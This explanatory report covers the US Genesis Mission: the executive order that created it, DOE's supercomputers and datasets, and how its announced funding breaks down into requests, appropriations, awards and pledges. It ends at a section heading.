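# The US Genesis Mission: its computing power, data and funding

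## What the executive order set up

The Genesis Mission is a US federal programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump created it on 24 November 2025 by Executive Order 14363, and the US Department of Energy (DOE) runs it. The plan is to join the department's supercomputers, the scientific data that federal agencies have gathered over decades, and private companies' AI models and hardware in one shared system. Researchers in government, universities and industry would use it to work on a list of national problems.

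A large part of the Department of Energy's work is physics. It maintains the country's nuclear weapons through a semi-separate branch, the National Nuclear Security Administration, and oversees 17 national laboratories, some of which date from the wartime project to build the atomic bomb. Its Office of Science funds most of the department's basic research and operates supercomputers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Argonne in Illinois and Lawrence Berkeley in California, where outside scientists can apply for computing time. The department's launch release, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), says the mission can draw on roughly 40,000 scientists, engineers and technicians.

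### The Platform

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can direct how they use the powers and money they already have. The text of this one, which the *Federal Register* (2025) printed as *Launching the Genesis Mission*, runs to seven sections, and the third holds most of the substance. Under it the Energy Secretary must establish and operate the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform, from here on), with six components:

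1. High-performance computing, meaning the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud systems, for training large AI models, running simulations and putting finished models to use.
2. AI frameworks, including AI agents: programs that carry out a chain of steps on their own, here to explore possible designs, assess experimental results and automate routine work.
3. Computational tools, such as predictive models, simulations and software for optimising a design.
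4. Foundation models for particular sciences. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data, which researchers then adapt to narrower tasks.
5. Secure access to datasets: federal, open and proprietary ones, plus synthetic data that DOE's own computers generate.
6. Experimental and production tools, so that AI can help to run laboratory experiments and manufacturing as well as calculations.

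The order does not specify a number of processors, a computing speed or a number of datasets, and the Secretary must provide the six components only "to the maximum extent practicable". The first component includes the laboratories' supercomputers, many of which DOE already had. The department can therefore satisfy much of section 3 by connecting existing resources, and the order alone does not show how much new equipment the mission involves.

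Several teams share the building work. The Office of Science funds two of the main ones, according to its March 2026 slide deck, *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (Department of Energy, 2026). The first, the American Science Cloud, is to link models, curated data, workflows and computers across the laboratories. The second, the Transformational AI Models Consortium, writes reusable software for building and testing scientific models. The department's nuclear security branch also funds teams.

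### Fields and challenges

The order ties the Platform to problems that the government chooses. Within 60 days the Secretary had to send the White House at least 20 "science and technology challenges of national importance", spanning six priority fields:

- advanced manufacturing
- biotechnology
- critical materials
- nuclear fission and fusion energy
- quantum information science
- semiconductors and microelectronics

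The order introduces these six headings with the word "including", which left DOE free to go beyond them. The 26 challenges DOE announced in February 2026 cover the electricity grid, water supplies for energy production and the tuning of particle accelerators, none of which fits neatly under the six headings. By July the list had grown to 33, as FedScoop reported in *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026), because other agencies had added their own problems. The order provides for a yearly revision, so the number will probably change again.

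### Who leads it

The order gives "general leadership" of the mission to the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, Michael Kratsios, who also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. His job is to coordinate the other agencies and issue guidance. Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying out the mission within DOE, including setting priorities. The order allowed Wright to hand daily operations to a senior political appointee, and on the day of the signing he named Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, as director. Gil still led the mission a year later, when Zhang (2026) interviewed him for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

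Kratsios has "general leadership" under the order, but his authority over the other agencies is loose. The order has him convene "relevant and interested agencies" and help them align their AI programmes with the mission, as far as the law permits. Each agency keeps its own budget and legal duties. Twenty agencies had joined by July 2026.

Section 5 covers work with companies and universities. It requires the Secretary to draw up standard partnership agreements, rules on who owns and may license inventions (including those from AI-directed experiments), and procedures for vetting anyone who wants access. DOE has since set up a membership body, the Genesis Mission Consortium, as the single point of contact for outside partners.

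### The deadlines

The order counts its deadlines in days from the signing. In calendar dates they fall as follows.

| Time after signing | Date | What the Energy Secretary must do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Submit the list of at least 20 challenges |
| 90 days | 22 February 2026 | Identify the federal computing, storage and networking available to the mission, and what industry partners could supply |
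| 120 days | 24 March 2026 | Identify a first set of data and model assets, and plan how to add datasets from other agencies, universities and companies |
| 240 days | 22 July 2026 | Review the robotic laboratories and production facilities that could run AI-directed experiments |
| 270 days | 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate a first working capability of the Platform |
| 1 year | 24 November 2026 | Report to the president, and again every year |

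Nearly all of this is paperwork: lists, plans, a review, a report. Only the 270-day item calls for a machine that does something, and it has three qualifications. The Secretary must "seek to" demonstrate the capability, one challenge is enough, and the duty depends on available appropriations. DOE could therefore meet every date with the Platform still far from complete. (What it had actually built by those dates is a separate matter, and depends on the computers and the data.)

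The annual report must cover the Platform's status, its integration across the laboratories, its users, research results, partnerships with companies, and any further legal authority the mission needs. It goes to the president through Kratsios and the White House budget office, and the order does not require anyone to publish it. On the due date, the Department of Energy released a public summary, *FACT SHEET* (2026), which is separate from the report. The fact sheet uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the order uses "artificial intelligence".

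### The aim DOE added

The order contains no numerical goal. The closest it comes is a promise to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment into research and development", but it gives no multiple. In its launch release the same day, DOE set a goal to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade". Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, lists the doubling among goals that the mission picked up over its first year, but DOE had announced it on the first day.

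DOE has since repeated the aim in different words. Gil's statement at the launch referred to doubling "R&D productivity", while the 2026 fact sheet refers to "American scientific productivity and impact". These may not be the same quantity, and the release defined neither a starting level nor a way to measure it.

### An order without money

The order committed no funding to the project, as McKenzie (2025) reported the day after the signing in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. Section 7 makes the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", and a near-identical phrase appears six more times, applied to the first demonstration, the expanded list of challenges, the agencies' use of the Platform, the plan for bringing in their data and infrastructure, the joint funding competitions and the fellowships. The only expense the order assigns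 is the cost of its own publication, which DOE had to pay.

The wording is standard in executive orders because the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under a law that Congress has passed. The Antideficiency Act also forbids agencies to spend money, or to sign contracts that bind them to spend it, before Congress has provided the funds. A president can rearrange priorities within those limits but cannot create a budget.

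Congress had not settled DOE's budget for fiscal 2026 when Trump signed the order. A stopgap law of 12 November 2025 funded the department until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). The mission therefore had to start on money that Congress had already provided. The 2025 tax law and other DOE appropriations funded the first awards, according to DOE's announcement, which insideHPC reprinted as *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025).

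The order can still have an effect, because an energy secretary has some room to steer existing research money towards a new priority. But this leaves less for the work that money would otherwise have funded, which is why reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to the mission became contentious enough for him to dispute them in his interview with Zhang.

### How federal money moves, and what a commitment is

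Announcements about the Genesis Mission use several kinds of dollar figures, often close together. Four of them come from the ordinary federal budget process. The definitions below follow *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process* (2005) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

A **budget request** is the president's proposal to Congress, usually sent early in the calendar year for the fiscal year that begins on 1 October. It provides no money, and Congress may ignore it. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the White House requested a large separate budget for DOE's Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, created in late 2025 to oversee the mission. Wilkinson reported that both chambers rejected the proposal.

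An **appropriation** is a law by which Congress makes money available for a stated purpose. It lets an agency take on obligations (binding promises to pay, such as signed contracts) and make the payments. Before an appropriation becomes law, House and Senate committees publish draft bills with their own figures. These figures are better evidence than a budget request of what Congress will do, but agencies can't spend the money until both chambers pass the same text and it becomes law.

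A **continuing resolution** is a stopgap law that keeps agencies funded, usually near the previous year's level, when the full appropriation is late, as it now normally is. The current one holds most programmes at their 2026 levels until 11 December 2026 or until a full-year law replaces it, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Stopgaps also tend to bar new activities. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists such a ban among the standard provisions of the committee's version. A ban like this affects a young programme more than an old one because more of its work has yet to start.

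An **award** is money that DOE has selected a research team to receive. It comes out of an appropriation, so adding the two together counts the same dollars twice. Awards often run for several years, and the headline figure normally covers every year. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026), which announced the main round of projects in July 2026, states that selection "is not a commitment by DOE to issue an award or provide funding". After selection, DOE negotiates with the teams and can withdraw during negotiations for any reason.

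In the mission's announcements, a **commitment** is looser than any of these and means only that an agency or company has said it will contribute. It may include money that the agency already had. For example, Kratsios told a House committee that the federal agencies' joint pledge would draw on the National Science Foundation, NASA and others, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. A commitment may also include money that is not yet available. The Defense Department's share, announced in July 2026, included a sum for the following fiscal year, for which Congress had passed no appropriation.

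Companies often commit **in-kind contributions**, meaning computing time, model access or equipment instead of cash. When the Department of Energy (2026) announced its partners' support that July, it listed computing credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, expertise, research partnerships and direct funding, and gave one total for all of it. If computing credits are counted at list price, they may cost the company much less than the stated figure. Their value to a laboratory depends on whether its scientists needed that particular service.

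Funding figures for a single programme can vary widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose Congress gave a programme $30 million last year and the president requests $100 million for this year. Congress is late in passing the appropriation, so a ten-week continuing resolution funds the programme at last year's rate, providing about $6 million. Congress then appropriates $40 million for the full year, including those ten weeks. DOE selects teams for awards totalling $45 million over three years, with $15 million coming from this year's appropriation. Another agency commits $25 million from its existing grant budget, and a cloud company commits computing credits that it values at $20 million.

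The figures in the press releases add up to $236 million. Congress made $40 million in cash available to the programme this year, $10 million more than last year. Of the awards, $30 million depends on later budgets. The other agency's $25 million is actual funding, but it would probably have gone to research anyway. The company's credits will cover computing but not a graduate student's salary.

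## The supercomputers and the datasets

Computing for the Genesis Mission comes from three sources. DOE's laboratories ran some of the world's fastest supercomputers before the order. In October 2025, a month before Trump signed it, the department announced four more under partnerships with chip companies, Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne. Of these, only Lux is known to be running as of early December 2026. Companies are also giving researchers time on company-owned hardware.

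### Machines the laboratories already had

Supercomputer speeds are usually given in exaflops, and one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. By late 2024 the United States had three machines faster than that, according to insideHPC's *TOP500 at SC24* (2024). All three belong to DOE laboratories, and Congress funded them before the mission existed.

Frontier, at Oak Ridge, was the first computer to pass one exaflop, in 2022. Aurora, at Argonne, has 63,744 graphics processing units (GPUs), according to ADMIN Magazine's *Aurora Exascale Supercomputer Officially Deployed for Research*. GPUs are chips that do many calculations at once, and most AI runs on them. HPCwire's *Argonne’s Aurora Supercomputer Breaks Exascale Barrier* (2024) reported that Aurora reached 1.012 exaflops in May 2024 using 87% of its hardware. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, ranked first in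 the world in November 2025, according to StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025). Its main job is nuclear weapons research, so few outside scientists can use it.

DOE counts some of this older equipment towards the mission. Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists Aurora among the computers now supporting Genesis, along with a smaller machine called Polaris and a service that lets researchers use AI models on the laboratory's hardware.

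### Why "AI exaflops" are a different unit

The figures for the new machines look far larger than Aurora's 1.012 exaflops, mostly because they measure something else.

The Top500 ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a huge set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers, which are precise to about 16 significant digits. Companies that sell AI hardware usually quote its speed with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers instead. A common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so the computer has to store the result of 4 plus 1 as either 4 or 6.

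AI models can tolerate this lower precision because each output depends on a very large number of small multiplications, whose rounding errors mostly cancel, and because software rescales blocks of numbers to fit the format. A simulation of a fusion plasma tolerates it less well. It calculates each moment from the one before, perhaps millions of times, so an early rounding error can grow through every later step. When El Capitan took first place in 2024, the industry analyst Addison Snell told insideHPC that high-precision computing was "still paramount" for DOE's science, which relies mainly on modelling and simulation.

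Short numbers are also much cheaper to process, because the circuits are smaller and memory can deliver more numbers each second. Lux shows how much difference this makes. Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives three theoretical maximum speeds for it, plus the speed it reached in the Top500 test:

| Figure for Lux | Exaflops | What it is relevant to |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit maximum | 40 | Running finished AI models |
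| 8-bit maximum | 20 | Training AI models |
| 64-bit maximum | 0.317 | Simulation |
| 64-bit, measured | 0.221 | Top500 rank (14th, November 2026) |

Lux's theoretical maximum is the speed of one GPU, 78 trillion 64-bit calculations a second, multiplied by the number of GPUs, a little over 4,000. That comes to 0.317 exaflops. In the Top500 test, the machine reached about 70% of that, or 0.221 exaflops. The 4-bit figure of 40 exaflops is 181 times that 64-bit result.

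Lux is a 40-exaflop computer at 4-bit precision, but at 64 bits it is less than a quarter as fast as Frontier, which passed one exaflop in 2022. Comparing Lux's 4-bit figure with Frontier's 64-bit figure would wrongly suggest that Lux is about forty times as fast. The 4-bit figure is the useful one for a team that wants to run a large language model, but it should be compared only with other 4-bit figures.

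### The four partnership machines

| Machine | GPUs | Stated performance | Who pays | First target date | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (Oak Ridge) | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | 0.317 exaflops at 64-bit, 40 at 4-bit | AMD and DOE | Early 2026 | Running |
| Discovery (Oak Ridge) | AMD MI430X, number not given at announcement | "Exascale" | DOE and companies | 2028 | Planned |
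| Equinox (Argonne) | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 2,200 "AI" exaflops, together with the first design of Solstice | Split not disclosed | First half of 2026 | Opening not confirmed |
| Solstice (Argonne) | 100,000 Nvidia: first Blackwell, now Vera Rubin | 5,000 exaflops, precision not stated | Split not disclosed | None given | Planned |

Lux arrived late. AMD, which makes its chips, first promised it for early 2026, but by July expected funded projects to start using it in October. Lux entered the Top500 on 16 November. Four days later, Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* that it was live and called it the first Genesis Mission supercomputer.

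The plan also seems to have changed. Lux was going to use Oracle's cloud system, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* (2025), but the laboratory's current description of the machine does not mention Oracle.

Discovery is the larger Oak Ridge project and the successor to Frontier. The computer maker HPE will build it around an AMD chip that has not yet been used in a DOE machine. AMD intends the chip for both simulation and AI. Lux and Discovery together cost more than $1 billion in public and private money, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*.

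The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, Argonne National Laboratory's own release and Nvidia's release (2025) all give the same counts for Argonne's systems, with 10,000 GPUs for Equinox and 100,000 for Solstice. These counts should be treated with caution because all three organisations are partners in the project and they describe planned installations rather than working hardware.

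The sources conflict on Equinox's progress. Nvidia's *Powering the Next American Century* described it as "being stood up now" in May 2026. Argonne's undated description, which was online in June, puts both machines "in the planning stages", but it may have been out of date. If Lux was the first Genesis machine to go live, in November, then Equinox missed its target of the first half of 2026.

Nvidia now plans to build Solstice with 100,000 of its newer Vera Rubin chips instead of the 100,000 Blackwell chips originally announced. *DOE teams with Oracle, Nvidia to build its largest AI supercomputer* (Marshall, 2025) reported that DOE gave no cost for the Argonne project and no delivery date for Solstice at the launch. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood found it unclear who was paying for Solstice or where it would go. Argonne has since settled the location, with both machines on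 its campus and Equinox in an existing computer building.

Nvidia's performance figures are almost certainly for 4-bit numbers. The original 2,200 exaflops, spread over 110,000 chips, comes to 20 petaflops each (a petaflop is a thousandth of an exaflop), which matches the maximum 4-bit speed Nvidia advertises for Blackwell. At 64 bits the same chip reaches roughly 0.04 petaflops, so the two machines as first designed would have had a 64-bit maximum of about 4.4 exaflops. That is still very fast, but 500 times slower than the headline figure. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* warned at the time that the figure had to be interpreted in light of how the Top500 measures speed.

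Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's supercomputing business, made a bolder comparison in May 2026. He put Solstice at 5,000 exaflops, five times the whole Top500 list combined. That implies a total of 1,000 exaflops for the list, which can't be right by the Top500's own measure. El Capitan led the list at the time with about 1.8 exaflops, so even 500 machines as fast would total only 900, and most machines on the list are much slower. Buck may have converted the other machines' speeds to a lower precision, but Nvidia's account of the talk does not explain the comparison.

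### Who gets the time

DOE has traditionally bought its supercomputers outright and awarded time on them to scientists through competitions. Under the new partnerships, a company helps pay for the machine and gets some of the computing time. Jon Peddie Research's *Super duper computer AMD does it again* describes an arrangement at Oak Ridge in which the laboratory supplies the building, power and staff, while the companies design, build and help finance the hardware. DOE gets new chips sooner than it would through a normal purchase, and the company gets a large customer and a place to test its products.

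Lux is the only machine for which the division of computing time is public. Oak Ridge operates it for DOE and expects it to provide 3.5 million node-hours a year. (A node-hour is one server, here with eight GPUs, running for one hour.) Half goes to the Genesis Mission and half to paying users, including AMD, which will use time for development and testing and offer some of it to its partners. Oak Ridge charges paying users the rate DOE sets for its user facilities.

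The mission's half is 1.75 million node-hours, equivalent to about 200 servers, or roughly 1,600 GPUs, running nonstop all year. Public science receives at most this much, because mission projects can include companies. Under this division, a university scientist without a Genesis project gets no free time and would have to buy it. The minimum purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, a tenth of the paid half, which few university groups could afford.

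Paying users may keep their results private, and DOE's security rules also let them bring export-controlled work. Oak Ridge National Laboratory says one attraction for them is being able to use thousands of GPUs for a short time without a long-term reservation. Income from this half should help cover running costs, but the laboratory does not state the rate in dollars, how AMD and DOE split the cost of the machine, or which of them legally owns it.

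The split could be quite different at Argonne. DOE has to pay its share of the money for new machines, and the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* allocates part of a $1.2 billion request to buying and running AI supercomputers at both laboratories. Both chambers of Congress oppose that request, so companies may have to pay for more of Solstice, and they would presumably want more of its computing time in return.

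### Computing lent by companies

Companies will own some of the computing that the mission uses. In the October 2025 agreement, Oracle offered the Department of Energy immediate access to Nvidia chips in Oracle's data centres, for use while the Argonne machines were being built. By December 2026 about 70 partners had promised computing, access to AI models and other help that they valued at $2.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). Nvidia's contribution is spread over five years and includes staff and expertise as well as computing.

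These offers are hard to add to the table of machines because a dollar figure does not specify how many chips a scientist can use, what kind, or for how long, and the capacity goes away when the offer ends. This capacity can still be the quickest to use because the hardware already exists.

Some of the help comes as tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies count to charge for a model's use. Heavy use by all the laboratories' scientists and engineers would be expensive. Gil estimates that about 75% of their tokens will need to come from open models, which anyone can download and adapt, running on outside providers' computers. He expects the laboratories to adapt existing models with their own data instead of building leading ones from scratch, which makes the data at least as important to the mission as the chips.

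### The data

The order describes federal scientific datasets as the largest such collection in the world but does not name individual archives. DOE's own holdings include the Materials Project at Lawrence Berkeley, which has calculated the properties of more than 150,000 compounds. The Joint Genome Institute, which the same laboratory runs, sequences the DNA of plants, fungi and microbes. DOE's X-ray and neutron facilities produce images of materials and proteins, and its field stations have measured clouds and sunlight since the 1990s. Other agencies would add their own collections, such as NASA's satellite records.

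The order gives no total volume either. The storage system that Lux shares with Frontier has a capacity of more than 600 petabytes, or 600 million gigabytes.

Most of these archives grew up to serve specialists, who know how to read them. A model needs more explicit data, and the order's 120-day task covers some of the work: digitisation, standardisation, metadata and provenance tracking. Suppose an X-ray facility has ten years of images of battery materials. If different detectors saved them in different file formats, someone has to convert them to one. The images are of little use without metadata describing each sample, its temperature and the detector's settings, some of which may exist only in a student's notebook. Provenance is the record of where each image came from and what software has altered it since. If a detector turns out to have been faulty for six months, researchers need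 that record to find and remove the bad images.

Access rules can stop a project even when its data is ready to use. Companies' data may be secret, medical records have privacy protections, and some nuclear data is classified. Lux's current security controls permit export-controlled data, but Oak Ridge has not yet added the stricter controls needed for protected health information and for data under the US arms-trafficking rules. A team training a model on patient records would therefore have to wait or use another computer.

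In some fields the data does not exist yet. A mission-funded project at the University of California San Diego aims to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold. RNA is a chain-like molecule that carries genetic instructions and controls many processes in the cell, and its folded shape affects what it does. AI became very good at predicting protein shapes partly because biologists had spent fifty years adding measured structures to a public archive. That archive has far fewer RNA structures, so models have much less to learn from.

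A fivefold increase could help a lot, but a model will learn little from the new structures if many of them are slight variations on old ones. It also matters where the entries came from. A laboratory measurement and a computer's prediction can look identical in a database, and a model trained on predictions as though they were measurements will reproduce the errors in those predictions.

In November 2026, a year into the mission, Gil told Wilkinson that "a huge amount of effort" was still necessary to make existing datasets AI-ready. The work is slow because it depends on people who understand each experiment, and extra GPUs do little to speed it up.

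DOE's 2027 budget request would end most of the department's Earth and environmental data management, even though some of the mission's challenges, such as the one on water supplies for energy production, would presumably need this kind of data. Ending the management would not necessarily delete any files, but an archive gradually becomes harder to use when fewer people correct errors, update formats and answer questions. Congress had not decided on the proposal as of early December.

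### What users can do now

Oak Ridge has the closest thing to a working example of the Platform. A team with time on both Frontier and Lux can run a simulation on Frontier, save the results to the shared storage and train an AI model on them with Lux. At Argonne, researchers can send questions to language models and scientific models without setting up the hardware themselves. Each of these services runs within one laboratory, while the Platform is supposed to connect all 17.

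The American Science Cloud is the part meant to make those connections. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission* calls it the mission's "cornerstone" but lists no services that scientists can use through it. The Department of Energy's main page for the mission, *The Genesis Mission* (2025), still said the mission "is building" the Platform when the department updated the page on 18 September 2026. Gil expects 15 federal agencies to bring their funding and researchers to the shared system in 2027, so for most of the government the system is still a plan.

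It is not clear whether the 270-day demonstration, due by 21 August 2026, took place. In mid-September, the latest news items on the department's page included a programme for open AI models on 7 August and a quantum computing competition on 17 September, but nothing about a demonstration between those dates. Wilkinson counts the unveiling of the Platform among the first year's milestones, and Gil said he had given demos to congressional committees, so DOE evidently has something to show. One of those demos may have been the 270-day demonstration, since the order did not require it to be public.

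## Money requested, appropriated, awarded and pledged

Federal agencies have committed "more than $5 billion" to the Genesis Mission, the largest sum attached to it (White House, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). They are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as money. The Department of Energy's latest round of research awards came to $159 million (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). The table sorts the main sums by kind.

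| Sum | Kind | Date | Years covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million for AI models and data | Appropriation | July 2025 | Available to September 2026 | 2025 tax law |
| $320 million for the American Science Cloud and model-building teams | Awards | December 2025 | Unclear | FedScoop |
| $293 million for research teams | Call for proposals | By April 2026 | Nine months or three years, depending on the project | Department of Energy |
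| $60 million for a nuclear energy project | Award, subject to negotiation | July 2026 | Three years | Department of Energy |
| $159 million for 12 larger projects | Awards | October 2026 | Three years, under the call's terms | Department of Energy |
| $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office | Budget request | April 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Department of Energy |
| About $467.8 million across three DOE offices | Ceiling in a Senate draft | November 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Wilkinson |
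| More than $5 billion from federal agencies | Commitment | July 2026 | Not stated | White House |
| $2.5 billion from companies | Commitment, largely in kind | By November 2026 | No common period | Wilkinson |
| More than $1 billion for Lux and Discovery | Public and private investment | October 2025 | Not stated | TechInformed |

Many of these figures overlap, so their sum, about $11.1 billion, is not a meaningful total. The $150 million helped pay for the $320 million. The $60 million and $159 million awards came from the competition that DOE advertised at $293 million. The request and the Senate ceiling are rival proposals for the same fiscal year, and Congress has enacted neither. The agencies' $5 billion may include DOE's own awards, and the companies' $2.5 billion may include part of what AMD is spending at Oak Ridge.

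### The awards

Gil announced the first $320 million at a House science committee hearing in December 2025, FedScoop reported. The money is for preparing the national laboratories' data, building AI models with it and starting on the shared computing system. Part of the money came from Section 50404 of the 2025 tax law, which provided $150 million for work of this kind, so at least $170 million had to come from DOE's other appropriations.

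Laboratories, universities and companies could compete for two sizes of award in the Department of Energy's $293 million call. Phase I gives a small team $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and Phase II gives a larger team $6 million to $15 million over three years. Teams could apply directly for either phase, and successful Phase I teams can compete for Phase II money later.

In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4. Including partners, 342 institutions are taking part, 157 of them companies. The department called the response to the competition the largest in its history. It did not give the total funding for the selected projects.

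The call's limits allow a rough estimate. The largest project is Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads and which will use AI to speed up the deployment of nuclear energy. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) put it at $60 million over three years. Penn State, a partner in the project, described it as the first Phase II award, so the other July projects were presumably all Phase I. At $500,000 to $750,000 each, they would cost between $139 million and $208 million. Prometheus brings the July round to somewhere between $200 million and $270 million. (Prometheus alone is four times the call's upper limit for a Phase II award, so DOE either made an exception or added money from elsewhere.)

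This estimate is far below the "up to $5 billion" that Skinner (2026) reported the 278 projects would share. That figure is almost certainly a mix-up with the White House total announced on the same day. Divided equally, $5 billion would give each project $18 million, more than the call allowed even for a large team.

The October round added 12 Phase II projects, averaging $13.25 million each, and six more Phase I projects. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems will build a detailed computer model that researchers can use to plan how to run its SPARC fusion device. A team at the University of California, Irvine, will map underground reservoirs for geothermal energy. Fermilab, a DOE physics laboratory near Chicago, will use AI to design microchips that work in extreme cold and high radiation.

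DOE announced other funding on the same day. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, lists a graduate fellowship programme, an effort to develop quantum computers and $96 million for early-career researchers. The $96 million should probably not count as Genesis money, since DOE has run an early-career programme for many years. The fellowship is part of the mission. In *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026), DOE invites universities to design four-year doctoral programmes that combine AI with another science and include research periods at a DOE laboratory and in industry.

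### Why DOE counts 297 projects

The 278 projects from July and the 18 from October add up to 296, but DOE reported a first-year total of 297. The missing project is probably Prometheus. If the 278 were all Phase I projects and DOE counted Prometheus separately, the total would be 278 + 1 + 18 = 297. Penn State's description fits this because it treats Prometheus as a Phase II award, separate from the Phase I selections. DOE's July announcement fits it less well because it describes the $60 million project as the largest "among the selected projects".

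DOE could also have added a project between July and October with little publicity. Promotions from Phase I to Phase II can't explain the difference, since counting a promoted team only once would make the total lower than 296.

Under the call's terms, all 297 projects together would cost about $360 million to $430 million, well above the advertised $293 million. One possible explanation is that DOE pays for the 13 three-year Phase II projects in yearly instalments. Their first year would then cost about $73 million, and the Phase I projects would bring the first-year total to between $215 million and $286 million, which is within the advertised amount. DOE would then need about $146 million from later budgets to finish the Phase II projects it has already chosen.

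### Which accounts paid

Congress has never given the AI and quantum office any money of its own, and the Department of Energy (DOE) budget document shows zero for it in both fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026. DOE's fiscal 2026 appropriations act became law on 23 January 2026, two months after Trump signed the Genesis Mission order. The mission made awards that year even though the office had no budget line.

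The money for the July and October rounds came at least partly from the Office of Science. The Department of Energy (DOE) made the 12 large October awards through the office, and a DOE flyer lists July projects supported by the office's Biological and Environmental Research programme. That programme existed long before the mission and has its own line in the budget, so a Genesis award isn't necessarily new money from Congress.

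### The $1.2 billion request

The White House sent Congress its fiscal 2027 budget on 3 April 2026, asking for $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office. The money would help buy and run supercomputers, upgrade laboratory equipment and buildings, and support partnerships with companies. The office would also work with the Office of Science on prize-style competitions for quantum computers.

The Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026) explains that the request would have redirected $4.7 billion in uncommitted funds that Congress had already appropriated in the 2021 infrastructure law. The AI office would have received $1.2 billion, and a programme to support coal, gas, nuclear and other round-the-clock power stations the remaining $3.5 billion. A likely source for the AI office's share was the $8 billion that the law set aside for regional hubs meant to link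 producers and users of hydrogen fuel. DOE can't make such a transfer by itself, because Congress provided the money for another purpose.

The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* says instead that the administration "reallocated" the $1.2 billion from the Office of Science. The Congressional Research Service is more specific about the legal source, and the two transfers it lists add up correctly. But the same budget would have cut the Office of Science by $1.1 billion, nearly as much as the new office would have gained, so a member of Congress could reasonably see this as moving money from one office to the other.

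### What Congress has done

The House Appropriations Committee left the transfer out of its bill and gave the AI and quantum office no money. But according to the committee's summary, the bill increases support for AI, including Genesis, within the Office of Science. This would let DOE continue the work through an office that Congress already funds and oversees, but without the separate budget the administration wanted for machines.

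The committee also asked DOE for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to AGU (2026), a society of Earth and space scientists. DOE's justification for the $1.2 billion puts the whole amount on one line and assigns it to the department's Washington headquarters. It does not divide the money between Argonne and Oak Ridge, or between buying computers and running them.

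The House Appropriations Committee approved the bill on 20 May 2026 by 34 votes to 25, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (2026). The committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026) records a vote on an amendment the same day, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 9022* (2026) shows that the committee formally sent the bill to the House on 22 May. The Congressional Research Service dates the approval to 22 April, probably because of a slip in the month. The House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, moved the bill towards the floor on 23 June by 8 votes to 4, according to the House Rules Committee Democrats' *H.R. 9022* (2026).

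The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft later, on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Wilkinson reported that the draft recommends a combined ceiling of roughly $467.8 million for Genesis work at three DOE offices, but did not say how it would be divided among them.

The ceiling limits how much of their budgets the three offices may spend on the mission. It provides no new money, and the offices could spend less. It is 39% of the $1.2 billion request, but the request was for one office and mainly for computers and infrastructure, while the ceiling applies to Genesis-related work more broadly. The ceiling would easily cover a year's instalment on the existing Phase II projects, about $73 million. Whether it would also leave enough for new supercomputers depends on how DOE and the companies split the cost, and they have not disclosed the split for the Argonne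 machines.

As of early December, DOE was still operating at fiscal 2026 funding levels under the continuing resolution that expires on 11 December. The AI and quantum office's 2026 level was zero, so another extension on the same terms would give the office no money. DOE could still pay for Genesis projects from its research programmes, as it did in 2026.

### The agencies' $5 billion

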